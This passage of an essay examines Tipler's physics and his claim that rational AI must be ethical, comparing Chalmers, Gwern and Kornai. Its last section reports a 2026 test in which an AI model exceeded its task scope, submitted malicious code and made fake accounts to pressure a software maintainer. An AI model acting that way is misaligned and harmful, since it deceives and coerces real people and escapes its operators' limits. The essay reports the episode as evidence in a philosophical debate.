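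Chalmers was therefore right to doubt the claim as he stated it. Tipler has another argument for closure, from the absence of event horizons, which the example doesn't affect. But that argument depends on his disputed use of the Bekenstein bound, so collapse alone doesn't guarantee closure.

Measurements haven't shown whether our universe is closed. In 2018 the Planck satellite team combined its data with galaxy surveys and put Ω<sub>k</sub> at 0.001 ± 0.002. DESI's 2025 results, combined with background radiation data, gave 0.0023 ± 0.0011, which leans slightly towards an open universe. Neither result rules out the kind of closed universe Tipler had in mind. Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, calculated that the universe must grow to at least about 70³, or 343,000, times its present size for life to have time to send signals all the way around it. In a simple closed universe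 made of matter, that means a density at most about three millionths above critical. Present measurements are hundreds of times too coarse to detect this. A collapse at 1.63 times the present size would come much too early for Tipler's plan.

### Tipler's predictions

Tipler's 1994 book lists six testable predictions. One is that the universe ends in a single point, though he put a question mark after "testable" for it. Another concerns particles at unlimited energies. Physicists can compare the other four, at least in part, with measurements.

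| Prediction in 1994 | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Space is closed | Too close to flat to tell |
| The top quark has a mass of 185 ± 20 GeV | About 173 GeV |
| The Higgs boson has a mass of 220 ± 20 GeV | About 125 GeV |
| The Hubble constant is at most 45 km/s per megaparsec | About 67 to 73 |
| Early variations in density were equally strong on all scales | Nearly, but slightly stronger on large scales |

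(A GeV is a little more than the mass of a proton. Tipler made his two mass predictions together.)

Tipler's prediction about the top quark succeeded. Fermilab announced the particle's discovery in 1995, within the period he had given, although he already knew from indirect evidence that its mass was below 200 GeV. He was clearly wrong about the mass of the Higgs boson. The particle that experimenters at CERN announced in July 2012, six months after his commentary appeared, was 95 GeV lighter than he had predicted, an error nearly five times his stated margin.

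Tipler had derived the Higgs mass from life's need to move its information into a heat-resistant medium, which he took to be waves that fill the universe. This would require light to circle the universe several times while the universe stayed about the same size. He proposed that life could use the Higgs field to slow the universe's collapse for long enough, and that life's chances of doing so were best if the Higgs boson was as heavy as the Standard Model allowed.

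In 2024 Tipler disowned this mechanism. He told Horgan he had known in 1994 that the universe needed a period of acceleration, but had "stupidly" put it in the contracting phase, which forced him to assume an unusual link between the Higgs field and gravity. He called this the worst mistake of his life, because he could have predicted the acceleration that astronomers discovered a few years later. He now says the Standard Model supplies the acceleration without any such link. His proof from unitarity never used the old mechanism, so the Higgs result doesn't refute that proof. But the later version explains an acceleration that astronomers had already found, which is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

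Tipler also told Horgan about a new test, funded by the investor Peter Thiel. In Tipler's account of the Big Bang, the only field at the beginning was the component of the electroweak force that acts on left-handed particles. If that field has survived, the cosmic background radiation should consist mainly of it instead of ordinary light, and the radiation's power should vary differently with frequency. Tipler built an apparatus to look for this difference and says it has detected the same signal in every observation.

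A graph in an interview is weak evidence for such a large claim, and other groups would need to reproduce the result with their own equipment. A negative result would be inconclusive, because it could simply mean that the field hadn't survived. A positive result would be evidence about how the universe began, but it would not show that the universe will collapse or that anything intelligent will be there when it does.

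## Tipler's argument that a singularity must be good, and what Chalmers left unsaid

Even if Tipler were right about all the physics, that would not protect anyone alive today, because superintelligent life could kill off the species that made it and still steer the collapse of the universe. Tipler therefore needs separate arguments for the "inevitable goodness" in his title, and he gives three. He argues that rational thought contains an ethics that forbids AIs to destroy us, that our artificial descendants will look after us as children look after their parents, and that no life can survive without a singularity.

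### Honesty as part of intelligence

Tipler takes his ethics from the physicist Richard Feynman. In a graduation speech at Caltech in 1974, Feynman told students that scientists should report everything that might make their results wrong, as well as the evidence in their favour. He called research that looks scientific but lacks this honesty "cargo cult science". The writer Gwern Branwen quoted what Tipler made of Feynman's idea in lukeprog's *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (2012), a discussion thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In those passages, Tipler reasons like this:

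1. Feynman's description of science consists of moral imperatives, and it describes rational thought in general.
2. Rational thought therefore rests on a particular ethical system.
3. A program with human-level intelligence must contain this system, "otherwise it would not be an AI at all."
4. The system covers everything that rational beings do. It forbids them to destroy one another, because that would make Feynman's honesty impossible.
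5. So AIs will not destroy humanity.

In his abstract, Tipler adds that the distinction between values and facts is therefore "nonsense".

Tipler's argument goes wrong at the word "imperative". Gwern compared his claim to saying that looking both ways is part of rational street-crossing, and then making it a universal moral principle that AIs will obey. Just as looking both ways is good advice for anyone who wants to cross the street, reporting inconvenient data is good advice for anyone who wants to find out the truth, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants something else. Tipler also asks what a computer program is if not "a series of imperative sentences". Gwern answered that it could equally be a proof in logic or a set of equations, and another user, torekp, pointed out that it could be all of these at once. Torekp is right, but being a series of imperatives doesn't make a program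 moral, since a computer virus is one too.

Feynman limited his principle to scientific work. He told the students that he wasn't advising them on whether to deceive their wives or girlfriends when they weren't acting as scientists, which he left to them and their rabbis. People can follow a norm strictly in their investigations without valuing that norm elsewhere. A swindler, for example, has to keep careful track of the truth, at least in private. The physicists at Los Alamos checked one another's calculations scrupulously, and the bombs they built killed more than 100,000 people.

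Tipler comes close to conceding this. He writes that human brains contain Feynman's ethics whether or not we want to use it in all circumstances, and that we produce cargo cult science when we don't use it. If people can have the ethics and set it aside, he needs to explain why AIs could not. A LessWrong user called Incorrect made the objection more bluntly, pointing out that humans kill each other. Tipler could only reply that the killers are irrational, in which case our safety would depend on nobody building an irrational AI.

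The step from honesty to not killing is also weak. Gwern argued that if honesty requires other people, it can't be the basis of an ethics for all rational beings, since a rational being might be alone. Feynman's first principle was that you must not fool yourself, and a sole survivor could still obey it. An AI that had killed every human could also keep reporting its results honestly to other AIs.

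Gwern also asked where Tipler's morality appears in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent designed by Marcus Hutter, another contributor to the symposium. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> so that shorter programs count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The only place for values is the reward, which the designer can attach to anything. Will_Newsome objected that AIXI is not an AI in the relevant sense, because nobody has built one or shown that it would do anything except destroy itself. That is a fair objection to using AIXI as proof that an amoral superintelligence is possible. But Tipler says that rationality *contains* an ethics, and Hutter gave a detailed account of rational choice without one, so Tipler needs to explain what that account leaves out.

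About four years later, a user called TetrahedronOmega defended Tipler on different grounds, arguing that physics requires life to take control of all matter and steer the collapse, so existence selects whatever ethics makes this possible. On this view, individuals and groups can go rogue, but life as a whole cannot choose to wipe itself out. This defense drops the claim that an AI must be honest to be intelligent, and it makes the ethics depend on Tipler's derivation from physics. It also allows a rogue AI to kill every human as long as some other life survives.

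### Children and their parents

Tipler expects AIs to be among the intelligent beings who will decide whether to resurrect us. He argues that children try to keep their parents alive and well if doing so doesn't take too many resources, and that our successors will likewise resurrect us because it won't take too many in the far future.

In Tipler's cosmology, computing power grows without limit, so running a simulated human civilisation would eventually take up a negligible share of it. This removes only one reason for an AI to refuse to run the simulation, because an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to use even that small share on them.

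Whether AIs would care depends on how people make them. Chalmers thought in 2010 that uploads and enhanced humans would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. He was much less hopeful about machines produced by artificial evolution, since a process that selects for successful reproduction is unlikely to produce machines that put humans first. Tipler's comparison with children is plausible for uploads. For evolved machines, he would have to show that something replaces upbringing and shared biology, which don't always work even in human families.

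Gwern distrusted any argument built on rhetorical questions and offered, without vouching for it, a rival proof that we will all choose to die. Its premises were that a person can be in only finitely many mental states while remaining the same person, and would value only some of them. With infinite computing power, people would eventually go through all the states they valued, and could then choose to die. TetrahedronOmega replied that there might be infinitely many states worth having. Tipler later gave Horgan a similar answer, that nobody will run out of things to do because the complexity of the universe will grow without limit. But under the Bekenstein bound, a mind of fixed size and energy has only finitely many states. A person could avoid repetition forever only by growing without limit, and it isn't clear that the result would still be that person.

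### Which life survives?

Tipler's remaining argument is that a singularity is good because "life of any sort" can survive only if one happens. This argument depends on his physics but does not require AIs to be honest or kind.

The weak point in the argument is the phrase "of any sort". AIs count as life in Tipler's theory, so a future in which they replace us completely would satisfy the argument. His abstract ends by adapting St Paul: "If the laws of physics be for us, who can be against us?" But the laws as he describes them favor life in general, so "us" needn't include any humans.

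An event can also be necessary for something good without being good overall. Surgery may be the only way to save a patient, but the operation can still go wrong. Many singularities could lead to life at the end of the universe, including some that would be dreadful for everyone who lives through them. Because the final collapse is so far off, the argument also gives no reason to prefer a singularity this century to a more careful one in a million years.

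### What Chalmers wrote about AI values

Chalmers did not answer any of these arguments. His published views on AI values appear in passages about other people's ideas, so applying them to Tipler requires inference.

In 2010 Chalmers contrasted David Hume's view of reason with Immanuel Kant's. On Hume's view, a system could value anything, however intelligent and rational it was, while on Kant's, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be fully moral. He pointed out that if Kant was right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". AI++ would then be "supermoral as well as superintelligent", and presumably benign.

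That is close to Tipler's conclusion, and Chalmers listed several ways it could fail. An intelligent system might not be rational. Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could be intelligent without it. Intelligence might also influence values without improving them. The second objection applies particularly well to Tipler, because he includes honesty in his definition of AI and then presents it as a discovery about AIs.

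Chalmers sympathized more with Hume, though he said he could not be certain. In a footnote, he wrote that designs with goals independent of reasoning are certainly possible, at least in limited systems. He did not think it obvious that all AIs would have such a design, or that it would be an effective way to build AI. His 2010 article therefore gives reasons to doubt that superintelligence must be good, but does not prove that a bad superintelligence is possible.

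Chalmers's most relevant passage for Tipler's argument is an example he published two years before Tipler's article. He imagined an AI+ that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, and concluded that we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. Such a system could follow every rule in Feynman's speech. He also considered an AI+ that values humans only as part of all conscious or intelligent life, and thought the chances of human survival would then be "at best unclear". This is a problem for anyone who infers, as Tipler does, that the outcome will be good for people because life will survive.

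Chalmers's 2012 reply shows that he still regarded AI values as an open question. Robin Hanson had proposed handling conflict between humans and machines as societies handle conflict between generations, with contracts and law. Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to offer much more powerful systems, or that those systems would have much incentive to respect human law. He wrote that both "depend greatly on the values and motives of the AI systems". He thought even values like ours might not be enough, as the history of invaders and indigenous peoples suggests. Tipler's ethical argument would have given him an easy answer to this worry if he had accepted it, but he didn't mention the argument.

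Chalmers also teased the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whose superintelligent beings appeared to share Shanahan's own sympathies for Wittgenstein and Buddhism. By the same reasoning, Chalmers wrote, AI++ systems "will certainly be dualists!" Chalmers is known for defending dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. He thought it more likely that such systems would have philosophical insights that nobody has anticipated. The joke fits Tipler even better, since his AIs accept his physics, his ethics and the duty he proposes to raise the dead. But if nobody can anticipate what superintelligent beings will think, we also can't be confident that they will reject Kant.

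### A better argument from reason to morality

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried in 1978 to prove something like Kant's view without assuming any moral beliefs at all. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applied his argument to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with at least human levels of autonomy and reasoning. Slightly condensed, it asks an agent to accept these steps:

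1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, by my own standards.
3. To act for any purpose, I need freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. Every other agent who acts for purposes has the same right, for the same reason.

This avoids two of Tipler's difficulties. It applies to actions from the start, so an AI could not satisfy it by being honest in the laboratory and ruthless elsewhere. It also protects other agents directly, so there is no need to explain why killing them is a kind of dishonesty.

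The dispute is mostly about step 5. A chess player needs to keep her king safe, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to spare it. An AI might likewise recognise that it needs freedom without claiming a right to it. It could then accept that every other agent needs freedom too and still not care whether they get it. Gewirth responds at length to the objection that an agent could be amoral in this way, and Kornai reports that some philosophers find his argument close to watertight. Others, such as Kai Nielsen, think the conclusion "just has to be wrong" and that the task is to find the mistake.

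Kornai proposed turning Gewirth's argument into a formal proof that a computer could check. He wanted the same confidence in it as in a theorem about finite groups, which holds for a superintelligence just as it does for us. In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded a version of the argument in a proof assistant and derived its conclusion from explicit premises. Such a check can establish that the conclusion follows from the premises, but an AI could still reject a premise.

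The comparison with mathematics is also limited, because a machine can violate a right even if it can prove that the right exists, whereas no machine can build a finite group that violates a theorem about finite groups. Kornai takes this seriously and cites Robert Nozick's point that someone willing to be called irrational can "skip away happily" with his old beliefs. Kornai hopes that more capable AIs will restrain those that refuse to be moral. He also wants a further theorem showing that systems which accept Gewirth's conclusion have an evolutionary advantage, but he has no proof of it.

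An AI would also have to recognise humans as agents. Kornai notes that people have often denied rights to their opponents by calling them subhuman, and that nothing obvious stops an AI from doing the same to us. He imagines AIs deciding, for moral reasons, to remove all of humanity except one "Noah" family and start again. Kornai's argument is much stronger than Tipler's, but he presents it as a research programme with several unsolved problems, while Tipler presents his as a proof.

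### Putting humanity on ice

In 2024 Horgan asked Tipler whether he was worried that AI might destroy us. Tipler said that superhuman AIs "could exterminate humanity if they wished to do so." He wasn't worried, because he believed they would know from physics that they can resurrect us, and so would see wiping us out as "putting us on ice until they've sorted things out." He said that anyone who kills a person and can resurrect him is morally obliged to resurrect him.

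In the 2012 abstract, Tipler claims that the ethics contained in rationality would stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished". This is compatible with his 2024 statement if "could" there refers only to physical power, or if killing people doesn't count as destroying them when somebody brings them back. But a reader of the abstract would expect AIs not to kill everyone, whereas in 2024 Tipler allows that they might and promises only that it won't be permanent.

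If an AI killed everyone, the wait for resurrection could be very long. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler proposed that future computers could resurrect people by brute force, recreating every possible human being, which requires no records of the dead. Under the Bekenstein bound, the number of possible states for a 100-kilogram person inside a sphere one metre in radius has nearly 10<sup>45</sup> digits. Kornai cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe can perform about 10<sup>120</sup> operations, a number with only 121 digits. An AI that killed everyone this century could not use Tipler's method until it had vastly more computing power, which in his cosmology means waiting for the universe's final collapse. It could resurrect people sooner if it had scanned their brains beforehand, but then a great deal would depend on whether it had made the scans.

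An AI that knows how to resurrect people won't necessarily want to, either. Tipler says it would be morally obliged to, but this again assumes that AIs will do what morality requires. Worse, an AI that accepted his reasoning might have fewer scruples about killing people, since it would regard the harm as temporary. Physics alone also doesn't settle whether a recreated person is the one who died or only a copy, which is a question about personal identity.

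### A test in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since recorded a capable AI behaving dishonestly towards real people. In July 2026, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, described the behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty".

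AISI's researchers then repeated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. Being able to give the right moral answer did not reliably stop a model from acting against it, so Tipler and Kornai both need to show why an AI that can give the right answer would also act on it.

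What the model took to be real is harder to establish. It often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and in August AISI described the evidence on this as mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues found the model's justifications for this conclusion invalid. Tipler could argue that the model was fooling itself, as Feynman warned against, so its bad conduct came with bad reasoning. But it was still capable enough to plan and carry out a deception.

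One AI can refute a claim about all AIs, but Tipler could deny that Mythos 5 is a true AI. He told Horgan that he and Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030, so he could consistently say in 2026 that it had not arrived. Later systems could test his claim if he named in advance the abilities that a true AI must have. But if he also required honesty, no dishonest system could count against him, however capable it was, and his guarantee would cover only machines that had already turned out to be honest. Chalmers avoided this problem in 2010 by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, because he thought systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent".
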